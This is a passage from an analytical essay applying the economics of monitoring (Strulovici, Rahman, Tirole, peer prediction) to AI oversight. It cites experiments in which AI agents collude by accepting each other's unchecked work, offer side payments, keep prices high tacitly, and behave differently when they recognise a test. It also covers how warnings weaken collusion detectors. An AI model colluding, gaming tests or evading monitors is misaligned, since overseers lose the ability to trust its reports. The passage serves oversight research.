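The no-collusion condition also applies one step further along, where it requires *R*ₙ₊₁ to be at least *P*ₙ. Putting the two together gives

*R*ₙ ≤ (*λβ* + *δ*)*R*ₙ₊₁.

The bracketed term is less than 1 if the next monitor sometimes investigates honestly and investigations sometimes miss the proof. Each reward must therefore be larger than the one before.

It remains to show that the increases cannot shrink away to nothing. The bracket is closest to 1 when the next monitor hardly ever investigates and otherwise always accuses. But if honest investigation is too rare, monitor *n* has no reason to look before it accuses. Skipping the investigation saves it *c* and adds at most *βP*ₙ to its expected punishment, so *β* must be at least *c*/*P*ₙ. No punishment can exceed the largest reward available, *R̄*, because the next monitor's reward has to cover it. So *β* is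 at least *c*/*R̄*, and

*R*ₙ₊₁ ≥ *R*ₙ / [1 − (1 − *λ*)*c*/*R̄*].

With a detection probability of 0.8 and an investigation cost equal to a tenth of the largest reward, the divisor is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98, so rewards must grow by about 2% a round. If one monitor's reward is 5 and the ceiling is 10, the required reward exceeds the ceiling 35 rounds later. If the ceiling is raised to 100 while the investigation still costs 1, the growth slows to 0.2% a round, but the required reward still exceeds the ceiling after about 1,500 rounds.

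Reward growth of 2% a round is also the lowest case, and a strange one, because the next monitor would investigate honestly 10% of the time and accuse blindly the other 90%. If the monitor did each half the time, rewards would have to grow by 11% a round. If it investigated honestly half the time and dropped the case the other half, they would have to grow by 150% a round.

A breach 35 rounds away matters because it removes every earlier monitor's incentive to be honest. Where rewards can no longer rise, a monitor has no reason to be honest. The monitor before it then faces no honest check, so it has no reason to investigate either, and the same applies to each earlier monitor, back to monitor 1. Strulovici proves that when rewards are bounded and detection is imperfect, no monitor ever investigates and reports truthfully in any equilibrium without collusion. The other possibility is a collusive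 equilibrium in which monitors sell their findings.

I would not expect a real safety team to reason back from a 35th investigation that will almost certainly never happen.

The theorem assumes that monitors do that. It also assumes that neighbours agree on every bribe that would benefit both, and Strulovici notes that having two or more monitors at each level might make such agreement harder.

### Checking the monitors who stay silent

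In the basic version, a bribed monitor faces little risk because reporting that it found nothing ends the process. In an extension, Strulovici has the next monitor investigate reports of finding nothing as well as accusations, so a monitor that hid a finding can be punished.

The reward for an accusation still has to be high enough to beat a bribe and low enough not to encourage invented charges. Both are possible only if the next monitor's investigations are threatening enough. Let *a* be the probability that an investigation exposes a false accusation, and *b* the probability that it exposes a buried finding or a skipped check. Even if the next monitor always investigates honestly, the neighbour's punishment can be no larger than

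*a* × (punishment for a false accusation) + *b* × (punishment for improper silence).

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.3, at least one of the two punishments must be 25% larger than the neighbour's. Along some path, a punishment of 10 would have to grow to 93 within ten rounds. Punishments escalate in this way whenever *a* and *b* add up to less than 1.

When the share of false accusations that investigators expose and the share of buried findings they expose add up to 1 or more, this argument no longer rules out honest monitoring, though it doesn't show that honest monitoring will happen. This result is less pessimistic than the basic theorem. If investigators expose 80% of false accusations, they need to expose only 20% of buried findings to reach the threshold. For AI evaluation, this suggests recording which files an evaluator opened and which tests it ran, so that somebody can later tell an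 honest "we found nothing" from one that someone paid for.

*Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?* (Strulovici, 2016) describes a weakness of repeated checks. Each search that finds nothing makes guilt less likely and gives the next monitor less reason to look. Suppose a suspect is 50% likely to be guilty, an investigation costs 1 and has an 80% chance of finding proof if the suspect is guilty, and finding proof pays 10. Looking is worthwhile if the chance of guilt is at least 12.5%. After one honest search that finds nothing, the chance is about 17%, so the second monitor looks. After two, it is about 4%, so the third monitor doesn't look and nobody checks on the second.

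### Evidence that runs out

*Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) leaves out bribery and still finds that monitoring can fail because of information attrition. Evidence can be used up, decay or be destroyed, and later checkers then cannot repeat an earlier check.

His main example is a drug test in sport. An athlete gives two blood samples, and a different laboratory tests each one. Once the first laboratory has used its sample, the second holds the only evidence left, and nobody can contradict what it reports. If it gains by incriminating or clearing the athlete, it can do so whatever the blood contains. If it doesn't care either way, it has no reason to pay for the test. Its report therefore carries no information about the blood.

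The first laboratory can foresee this. Comparing its report with the second laboratory's will not reveal whether it told the truth, so it has no reason to run its test either. A thousand samples would not help. Honest testing would eventually leave only one, and the same reasoning would apply to that sample, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first. All thousand samples stay in the freezer because everyone expects that testing would eventually use them up.

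The general theorem covers cases in which nobody knows how much evidence exists. For given investigation costs and limits on rewards and punishments, it sets a minimum for the probability that at least one piece of evidence exists, another for the probability that at least two exist, and so on. If the actual probability falls below any of these minimums, nobody investigates in any equilibrium, whatever scheme of rewards is used within those limits and even if someone always delivers the rewards as promised.

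Investigators can avoid the trap even if the evidence is finite. With suitable incentives, honest reporting is possible if each discovery leaves the same chance, say 90%, that another piece remains, because no investigator ever knows that it holds the last piece.

Evidence that can be checked any number of times, such as a mathematical proof or the mass of the electron, is better still. Strulovici shows that with such evidence, suitable rewards can support honest reports until the group is as close to certain as it wishes. Suppose that each check gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, that the two answers seem equally likely at first, and that checking stops once one answer leads by three reports. A monitor earns 10 if its answer wins and loses 10 if the other answer wins. If later monitors are honest, the first monitor's answer wins about 81% of the time if it checked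 and 53% of the time if it guessed. Checking therefore earns it 6.2 on average and guessing earns 0.6, so it will check if the extra 5.6 outweighs the effort. Later monitors need larger rewards for answers that go against the prevailing opinion and turn out to be right.

This is a possibility result, and Strulovici assumes that someone will always pay the 10 and collect the fines. In a group with no arbiter, the members would have to do this themselves.

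### Which evidence about an AI can others check again?

Strulovici uses psychology experiments as an example of attrition, because taking part changes people and makes them unsuitable for a repeat. The paper does not discuss AI systems, so applying the distinction to them is an inference. For these systems, the most repeatable evidence is a model's stored weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Running the model does not change its stored weights, so the thousandth evaluator can test the same system as the first.

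| Evidence | Can a later checker repeat the check? | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Yes, any number of times | The developer deletes them, refuses access or supplies a different version |
| Complete logs of an agent's work | Yes, if every checker gets the same copy | Someone edits the logs, or the agent avoids leaving a record |
| Secret test questions | Only until they leak | The developer trains a later model on them |
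| Traces of an agent's actions on a live system | Rarely | Repairs and ordinary use overwrite them |
| What employees saw or heard | No | Memories fade and people leave |

Repeating a check does not help if the original evidence is bad. For fifteen years, police in Germany, Austria and France kept finding the DNA of one unknown woman, eventually at 40 crime scenes, because a worker at the factory that made their cotton swabs had contaminated them. Similarly, evaluators who all tested a different version of a model from the one in use would agree with one another but could be wrong about the deployed model. A digital fingerprint of the weights, published when the model is deployed, would let them confirm that they were testing the right version.

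Evaluators can lose access to evidence that still exists. Strulovici counts it as attrition when further experiments become politically impossible, and a developer's refusal to admit a second evaluator has the same effect. The researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in were in a position rather like the second laboratory's, to the extent that nobody else would see the same material. They may well have been scrupulous, but the prospect of a later check could have done little to keep them so unless they expected a court or a leak to reopen the matter.

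The attrition theorem applies only if the truth never comes out some other way, and faults in widely used AI systems often do come out. If an evaluator passes a model that later deletes customers' files, everyone learns something about the evaluation. Faults that stay hidden, or that appear years after the evaluator has moved on, give evaluators much less reason to be careful.

### Someone who cares about the truth

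Strulovici concludes that when evidence runs out, incentives are not enough and somebody has to care about the truth. He calls an agent non-ethical if its payoff depends only on what people report and do, not directly on what is true. A prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty is non-ethical in this sense.

The principled "intervenors" that Hurwicz described would fill this role if they have power as well as conviction, and any of the three guards in his circle could be one. He thought that intervenors might be rare but that some exist, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them.

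Hurwicz and Strulovici disagree about whether such people are necessary. Hurwicz's two examples of self-interest being enough without them, the voters and the ambitious officials, both rely on somebody with authority over the wrongdoer. In a group without an arbiter, Strulovici's argument is stronger wherever evidence is scarce.

If everyone knows that the last laboratory will test its sample and report the result truthfully, its report can be used to check all the earlier ones. Even a small chance of an honest successor can deter a monitor from guessing if the punishment is large enough. Suppose a monitor saves 1 unit by guessing, and half its guesses are wrong. If its successor is certain to be honest and expose a wrong guess, a punishment of 2 units offsets the saving. If the successor has only a 5% chance of being honest, the punishment must be 40 units.

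The others must also believe that the laboratory is honest. If everyone assumes an honest laboratory is corrupt, it cannot serve as a standard, because nobody will reward or punish anyone else based on its report. A corrupt laboratory that others trust can keep the earlier laboratories honest for as long as that trust lasts. Strulovici uses this to explain why losing trust in an institution can damage how well it works.

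Conscientious employees are the obvious candidates among the parties to AI monitoring. They can see evidence before it disappears, and some would rather lose their jobs than sign a false report. Many have the conviction that Hurwicz described but lack the power, and their employer can dismiss them, as OpenAI did with its three safety researchers.

An AI trained to be honest is a newer candidate. It could read far more of the record than any employee, and it has no salary to protect. Several parties could hold copies of it and ask each copy the same question. But the developer trains it, so the other parties cannot take its honesty for granted. *Honest Agents in a Corrupt Equilibrium* (Henke, 2015) studies a similar problem in taxation. Some taxpayers are honest, meaning that they cannot collude with the official who checks them, but the tax authority cannot identify them beforehand because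 strategic taxpayers can pretend to be honest.

Testing an AI's honesty has the same problem. Evaluators can repeat a test as often as they like because the model's weights are stored, but a model that recognises tests could pass every time and behave differently in use. An honest AI also lacks the power that Hurwicz required.

Strulovici suggests several ways to make honest monitors more common, including careful selection, professional oaths and giving monitors a financial stake in the truth. He predicts that oaths will appear where evidence is hardest to recheck, which would explain why witnesses in court take oaths but physicists do not. He also mentions juries, because a large pool of ordinary people is more likely than a few specialists to share the public's interests. Juries work less well when the evidence takes expertise to understand, as a model's internal records usually do.

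### Where the chain and the circle part

Self-interested monitors fail under the chain theorem but can succeed in Levine and Modica's model. Both results are valid because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when a monitor finds something.

In Levine and Modica's model, auditors punish automatically. Suppose instead that an auditor can offer to hide a bad finding in return for a bribe. If hiding a finding is as easy to detect as skipping an audit, then with the earlier numbers the auditor's expected punishment for hiding it is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 (the chance of another round, times the rise in the chance of a bad signal, times the punishment). The neighbour it audited would pay up to 10 to escape punishment, so any bribe between 1 and 10 leaves both better off.

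More auditing would not be enough to keep the circle working. Even if another round were certain, the auditor would have to face a punishment of 20 for its loss from staying silent to match its neighbour's gain. The next auditor would have to face 40, and the one after that 80, but the punishment in the circle is fixed. Strulovici considers Hurwicz's version of the circle vulnerable to collusion, partly because each guard has some indirect control over the guard who watches it, though he has not proved a theorem about circles.

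Bargaining breaks the chain as well as the circle, and the chain works once bargaining is removed. If every monitor receives a reward of 5 for an accusation and a punishment of 10 for a false one, false accusations bring no gain on average as long as the next monitor exposes at least half of them. The same two amounts work in every round, however long the chain. They fail only if a monitor with proof can bargain with the neighbour it has caught, because that neighbour will pay more than 5 to avoid losing 10.

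## The case that monitors can be paid to be accurate

A contract can pay a monitor for being right rather than for making accusations, but someone then has to know the right answer in at least some cases before the monitor reports.

### Why a flat wage and a bonus both fail

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that pays a monitor to be accurate. In its opening example, a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with each night's bills. If Ann pays Bob the same wage whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count the money. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch, he can report one every night without counting, and if she pays the bonus when the cash matches the bills, he'll report that it matches.

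An AI evaluator on a fixed fee is in Bob's position when it reports that it read 10,000 transcripts and found nothing, a report that comes with no proof others can check. Bonuses are safer when a finding comes with proof that anyone can check, such as a prompt that reliably makes a model misbehave.

In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count.

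Rahman points out that many organisations already do something similar. The US Transportation Security Administration tests baggage inspectors by superimposing images of bombs on their screens. Internal police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, workers who rate the quality of images occasionally get one whose quality is already known.

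### What the monitor earns by checking

Rahman's formal model has an owner, a worker and a monitor. Suppose the owner privately tells the worker to work 90% of the time and to shirk the other 10%. The monitor doesn't see these instructions, but it can find out what the worker did by checking, which costs it 1. The owner pays 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for a correct report of "worked", 10 for a correct report of "shirked", and nothing for a wrong report.

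| What the monitor does | Average pay | Cost of checking | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports the truth | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rests and says "worked" | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rests and says "shirked" | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The monitor therefore nets the same amount whether it checks or guesses without checking. If the owner raises both payments by 10%, the monitor nets 1.2 from checking and 1.1 from either guess, so checking becomes the better choice.

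The worker also needs a reason to work. Suppose working costs it 1 per round and the owner asks for a check in a random 20% of rounds. If the worker receives 5 each time a check confirms that it worked as told, it earns an average of 1 per round by working, which just covers the effort. A slightly larger payment makes working strictly better than not working.

The owner has to keep arranging for the worker to shirk sometimes. If the worker always worked, "worked" would always be the correct report, so the monitor could collect its pay without looking, and the worker would then have no reason to work.

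Planted shirking reduces the owner's output. Rahman suggests avoiding this loss by having the worker do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks, which the monitor has to report. An AI agent could similarly leave a harmless marker in its work, but the marker would test the monitor only if finding it took the same careful reading as finding real misconduct.

### Getting close with large payments

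Ideally, the worker would always work and the monitor would hardly ever have to check. No contract can achieve exactly that, but the owner can get as close as it likes by making the planted faults and the checks rarer. Economists call this virtual enforcement.

This scheme may need very large payments. If the owner plants shirking in 1% of rounds, the payment for correctly reporting it has to be 100, and at 0.1% it has to be 1,000. If checks happen in only 1% of rounds, the worker must also get 100 when a check confirms its effort. The owner's average cost doesn't grow, because it makes the larger payments less often. Each check still costs it an average of 2 in monitor's pay. But the monitor has to believe that the owner can and will pay 1,000. If nobody would believe a promise to pay more than 50, the owner has to plant shirking in at least 2% of rounds.

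A ceiling on payments is therefore less damaging here than in Strulovici's chain, where it destroys honest monitoring. An AI monitor's payment can be a number in its training signal, so a reward of 1,000 need not cost anyone money. But very rare, very large rewards make training erratic, so some ceiling remains.

Rahman also answers Juvenal's regress. The owner plants faults to deter the monitor's detectable shortcuts and can ignore the undetectable ones. A shortcut is undetectable in Rahman's sense only if the monitor's reports would be just as informative whatever the worker did, so a monitor that takes one is still doing its job.

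That argument assumes that the owner can order every kind of conduct that matters. But a developer can plant only the kinds of AI misconduct it knows how to produce. A monitor that learned to look only for those would earn full pay, yet it could miss a new kind.

### Is the secret-keeper an arbiter?

The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor what the owner said. The monitor can then collect its average pay of 2 without spending 1 on a check. The worker can ignore an instruction to work, because the monitor will report "worked" anyway. Rahman calls this a notable weakness. Different payments can remove the worker's reason to reveal the instruction for free, but with one worker and one monitor, no payments can stop the monitor from buying that information. Strulovici adds that the owner and the worker could also make a corrupt deal.

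Neither the worker nor the monitor can take over the owner's role. If the monitor owned the business, it would have to pay the worker itself once the work was done, so it would never confirm that the worker had worked. If the worker owned the business, it would set trick questions about its own conduct and could save money by changing the answers.

This matters for AI because a developer can be either the owner or the worker. It can act as the owner when its monitoring model watches its agents, since it has authority over both. When an outside evaluator judges the developer, the developer is the worker. If the developer also chose the planted faults and paid for the answers, it could plant easy faults, leak them or refuse to pay.

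In a version Rahman describes, the worker decides at random whether to shirk and afterwards reports what it did. The worker's and monitor's pay depends on whether their reports match. They can write this contract themselves, without an owner, if they can commit to destroying or selling something of value. But they could also collect by both reporting "worked" every time, with nobody working or checking. And if their reports failed to match, both might prefer to keep the money they had promised to destroy.

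Another version keeps the owner but removes its financial interest. This version has two workers, and the owner sometimes tells one of them to shirk. If the monitor gets one worker's instruction wrong, it pays a penalty to the other worker, and if it gets both wrong, it pays both. All the money moves between the monitor and the workers, so the owner gains nothing by lying about its instructions, and Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor the owner. But an owner with nothing at stake also has little reason to refuse a bribe.

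The owner could publish a sealed digital fingerprint of its instructions in advance, which would stop it from changing them later but not from leaking them. So the scheme still needs somebody whom both sides trust to keep the instructions secret and make the promised payments. That person is a kind of arbiter, but has a much smaller job than a court because they only compare reports with answers they already have and never judge a real case.

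### Planted cases that a model can recognise

In AI oversight, the counterpart of Ann's missing cash is a log of known misconduct that the developer slips into the logs a monitoring model reads. The developer can write this log itself or produce it by provoking an agent into misbehaving. It also includes logs it knows are clean, and it rewards the monitor for classifying both kinds correctly. Somebody could test an outside evaluator in the same way by giving it a model deliberately trained to have a fault.

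The monitor might recognise a planted log from superficial clues, such as odd file names. In the earlier example of the worker told to work 90% of the time, suppose these clues reveal the right answer 80% of the time, whichever instruction the owner gave. A monitor that relied on them would earn 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while one that checked would be left with 1 after the cost of checking. The owner would have to pay 2.5 times as much for checking to do as well, or 10 times as much if the clues were right 95% of the time.

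Higher pay cannot help if the monitor can tell test logs from ordinary ones, because it can read the test logs carefully, skim the rest, and still get an excellent score.

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The task resembles a monitor's job because the models were reading somebody else's transcripts. But Li and colleagues asked them directly, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Telling planted misconduct from real misconduct may also be harder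 than telling a benchmark question from an ordinary chat.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave little differently when they say they are being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

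That November, a small experiment found a much larger effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. That line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

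Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of comparable real uses. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61% of runs in which they guessed correctly, but in only 23% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real uses only approximately.

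These experiments tested models as workers, not as monitors, so they don't show that an AI monitor would skim ordinary logs, but they do show that good results on recognisable tests are weak evidence about real use. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and could not rule out that its low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025). Checking whether a model mentions the test is not a sufficient safeguard, because Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words.

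The obvious remedy is to build planted cases from real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, found that models suspected a test about as often in simulated deployments as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warned that a model may still notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, and that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Whoever plants the cases will therefore have to keep improving them.

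### Scoring reports against one another

Planted cases need known answers, which may not exist for questions such as whether a new model has a hidden fault. Peer prediction is a way of paying for honest reports when nobody knows the truth, by scoring each report on how well it predicts someone else's.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) designed the payment method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for product reviews, but their numbers can also describe two evaluators testing an AI model. Suppose the model is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound model passes each evaluator's test 85% of the time, and a faulty one passes 45% of the time. An evaluator that sees a failure knows the other still has a 54% chance of seeing a pass, so it would do better to report a pass if evaluators were rewarded only for agreeing.

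Under peer prediction, a central scorer turns each evaluator's report into a forecast of the other's report. If an evaluator reports "pass", the forecast gives a 71% probability that the other will also report "pass". If it reports "fail", that probability is 54%. The evaluator's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that its forecast gave to the other's report. Scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better. If the other evaluator is honest, an evaluator that has seen a failure scores −0.69 on average for reporting it and −0.75 for reporting a pass. Miller and colleagues show that the scorer can scale the scores up enough to also compensate evaluators for the effort of running the test.

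The method's weakness is that all the evaluators may agree on an uninformative answer. If both always say "pass", each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34 without testing anything, while honest testing gives a lower average of −0.63. The method also requires the evaluators' findings to be related. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, if the benchmark for a score is unrelated to what the evaluator saw, an evaluator earns nothing extra by being honest.

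*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a newer version to language models. This version scores a report by how much it improves a prediction. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of another participant's answer before and after seeing the report. If everyone always says "pass" and the expert already predicts this, a report doesn't improve the prediction and scores zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that when everyone starts with the same beliefs, no other equilibrium gives a higher score than honesty.

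The expert has to notice when evaluators aren't reporting honestly. With the numbers above, an expert that still expected honest reports would give about 0.09 each time to two evaluators who always said "pass", while honest evaluators would average about 0.015.

In their main trial, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers and then retrained it using peer-prediction scores. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers, and it worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. This result is encouraging for oversight because the monitor may be much weaker than the system it checks.

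The method worked better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Deciding whether an agent overstepped its instructions may be more like the humanities than mathematics.

Qiu and colleagues also put four copies of a model together and told some of them to lie. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the liars outscored the honest copies once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but the results were mixed when three of the four lied. They leave deliberate collusion as an open problem.

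Checking a few reports against a known truth may encourage accuracy more than comparing many reports with each other. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied a simple scheme that occasionally checks a report against a trusted evaluation and otherwise pays a fixed amount. It gave stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction schemes and needed fewer trusted evaluations. This is a reason to use planted cases wherever somebody can make them realistic, but the trusted evaluator is again somebody outside the group.

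### What would show that payments can replace an arbiter?

A monitor could score well on planted violations by recognising that they were planted, so researchers would also need to test whether it catches real misconduct. They could let agents do real work, have monitors read the logs, and later investigate a random sample of the logs exhaustively. If a monitor caught 90% of planted violations but only 40% of the real ones in that sample, the payments would have produced a monitor skilled at recognising tests.

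The experiment would also have to let participants cheat. Workers and monitors would need to be able to talk and make side payments, and whoever kept the secret would have to be a party who could gain by leaking it or refusing to pay. Qiu and colleagues' trial could not test for this kind of cheating because the researchers ran the scoring and applied the rewards themselves.

Other groups would do the same work under an independent arbiter. Payments could replace the arbiter if the groups without one caught about as many unplanted violations as the groups with one, and kept doing so after participants had time to look for profitable side deals.

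## Will the monitors and the monitored collude?

Rahman's contract fails if the worker can sell the monitor the answer, and Strulovici's chain fails if neighbours can bargain over evidence. Whether such deals are worth making depends on how much the monitored party would pay for silence and how much of that payment the monitor would receive. The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of this kind of collusion in 1986.

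### What silence is worth

In Tirole's model, a principal owns the business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor between them sometimes finds evidence about the agent. The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. If the evidence would harm the agent, the agent will pay the supervisor to hide it. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor more for revealing the evidence than the agent can pay for hiding it.

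Later versions of the model allow for side payments losing some of their value in transfer. A bribe may have to take the form of favours that are worth less to the supervisor than what the agent gives up to provide them, and keeping the deal secret uses up some value too. Suppose the agent would lose 10 if the supervisor reported the evidence, and a side payment loses 40% of its value. Even if the agent gives up the full 10, the supervisor receives only 6, so a reward of 6 makes reporting as good as silence for the supervisor, and a larger reward makes it better. The reward needed to match the bribe would be 1 if side payments lost 90% of their value and 10 if they lost nothing.

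In Strulovici's chain, large rewards tempt monitors to invent charges. Tirole's supervisor can't invent them, so the principal can safely set the reward high. Tirole's model therefore suits evidence that others can recheck, such as a stored log, better than a monitor's unsupported opinion.

It also needs somebody to pay the reward. As with Rahman's contract, this works better when a developer pays for evidence against its own AI than when it pays an evaluator for evidence against the developer.

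### What an AI has to offer

Even an AI with no money can do work that an overseer would not want to lose. An overseer that relies on a model to read logs or write code loses that help if it reports the model and the developer then withdraws it. If the help is worth 2 to the overseer, the reward for reporting has to exceed 2, even if the model never proposes a deal.

Models that check each other can also trade leniency. Suppose being reported lowers either model's payoff by 10. Model A finds a fault in model B's work and stays silent, expecting B to do the same for it one day. If A has a 50% chance of needing the favour and B would return it 80% of the time, the expected favour is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to A, the same as a side payment of 10 that loses 60% of its value. The favour is worth much less if the two models are unlikely to meet again or keep no memory between tasks.

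AI agents have offered side payments in at least one experiment. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put language models in control of two robot arms and a small robot car. The researchers told each arm to collect as many blocks as it could. One arm offered the car a share of its profit for blocking the other arm, and the car started an auction between the two arms. The agents came up with these deals themselves, though their prompts gave them competing goals.

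### Agents that accept each other's work

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes a larger experiment, a game in which two AI agents check each other's work. Each agent judges whether a piece of Python code has a bug. The agents then exchange short messages about their work and accept or reject each other's result. Under the rules, an agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. Logs are at least 2,000 characters long and messages are limited to 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. But each correct verdict earns both agents 10 points, and because their work is usually right, accepting usually earns points.

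Nobody told the agents to collude. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted, and considered collusion established after two such episodes. For each of three models, he saved the histories of 15 pairs that had reached this point, then resumed each history several times with one thing changed. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
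|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each improper acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion, but the agents' memory was enough to keep it going. These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because the experiment followed only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes.

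Replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding only while there was no reward. The newcomer then always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted improperly in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with one old colluder, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always returned to collusion, whether or not an old colluder remained. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different company's model.

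Partial resets were also unreliable. Cahyono tested three models, separately deleting the agents' past chat, their private reflections and the reasons for their verdicts. Collusion ended in only one of the nine combinations of model and deletion.

The agents had learned to accept summaries when full logs wouldn't fit within the message limit. The most effective remedy that left their memory intact was to remove that limit, which made the rule possible to follow. When the researcher did this and planted faulty work, agents with a history of collusion went back to checking properly and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

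The collusion looks less sinister than it does from the percentages alone, because the agents were waiving a rule that was impossible to follow, usually for work that was correct. In a smaller test of GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log. If the agent truthfully said "no", the partner would lose 10 points. Agents with a history of collusion had just accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, but none of them lied to the auditor.

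Another test came closer to a trade in leniency. One agent admitted that its work might be wrong, reminded its partner that it had accepted the partner's last piece, and asked for the same in return. The partner accepted faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases. But under the scoring rule, both agents would have lost points if the partner accepted faulty work, so it had little reason to agree. The auditor test did not reward lying either. Both results are encouraging for cases where this model would gain nothing from a side deal, but they do not show what it would do if it stood to gain.

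### Collusion without an agreement

Agents can also collude without discussing it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents tended to collude tacitly, keeping prices high without an explicit agreement, even when instructed not to. Instructing agents not to collude is therefore weak protection when the reward favours collusion.

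High prices alone don't show that agents are colluding, though. Cahyono tried a similar market with GPT-6-Luna and found that new agents started with prices above what a monopolist would charge, so replacing a colluder raised prices instead of restoring competition. Similarly, two monitors may miss the same fault without colluding, because they share a blind spot.

Communication gives agents another way to coordinate. *Colosseum* (2026) found that giving otherwise well-behaved agents a private channel can increase collusion in tasks where they are supposed to cooperate. The experiments could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate. Some discussions of collusion did not lead to collusion, and some agents acted collusively without saying so. A monitor that checks only messages or only actions will therefore miss some cases.

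### Does telling agents they are watched help?

The best evidence in these experiments comes from the penalty message in the table above. An unexplained penalty made little difference. Adding a message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion from 66% to 19%, but DeepSeek's only from 100% to 82% and Gemini's from 98% to 86%. In a small repeat with database searches, GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded in 1 of 20 episodes after the message and in 11 of 20 when the reward continued.

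These agents learned that somebody had caught and punished a particular violation, which is stronger than a general warning. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) gave agents a general warning, but they measured how well a detector worked rather than how often the agents colluded. The detector caught 87% of collusion attempts without the warning, 71% with it, and 55% when the researchers also told the colluders to avoid detection. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss.

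Even if a warning deters some collusion, it can make the remaining cases harder to find. The people running a detector would need to set its threshold again using agents that know about the detector.

### How reliable are collusion detectors?

Most of the evidence on detectors comes from agents that researchers instructed to collude. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) had committees of four agents vote on a decision, and in some runs told two of them to steer the vote secretly. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works, and combined the probe scores for all the agents into one score for the group.

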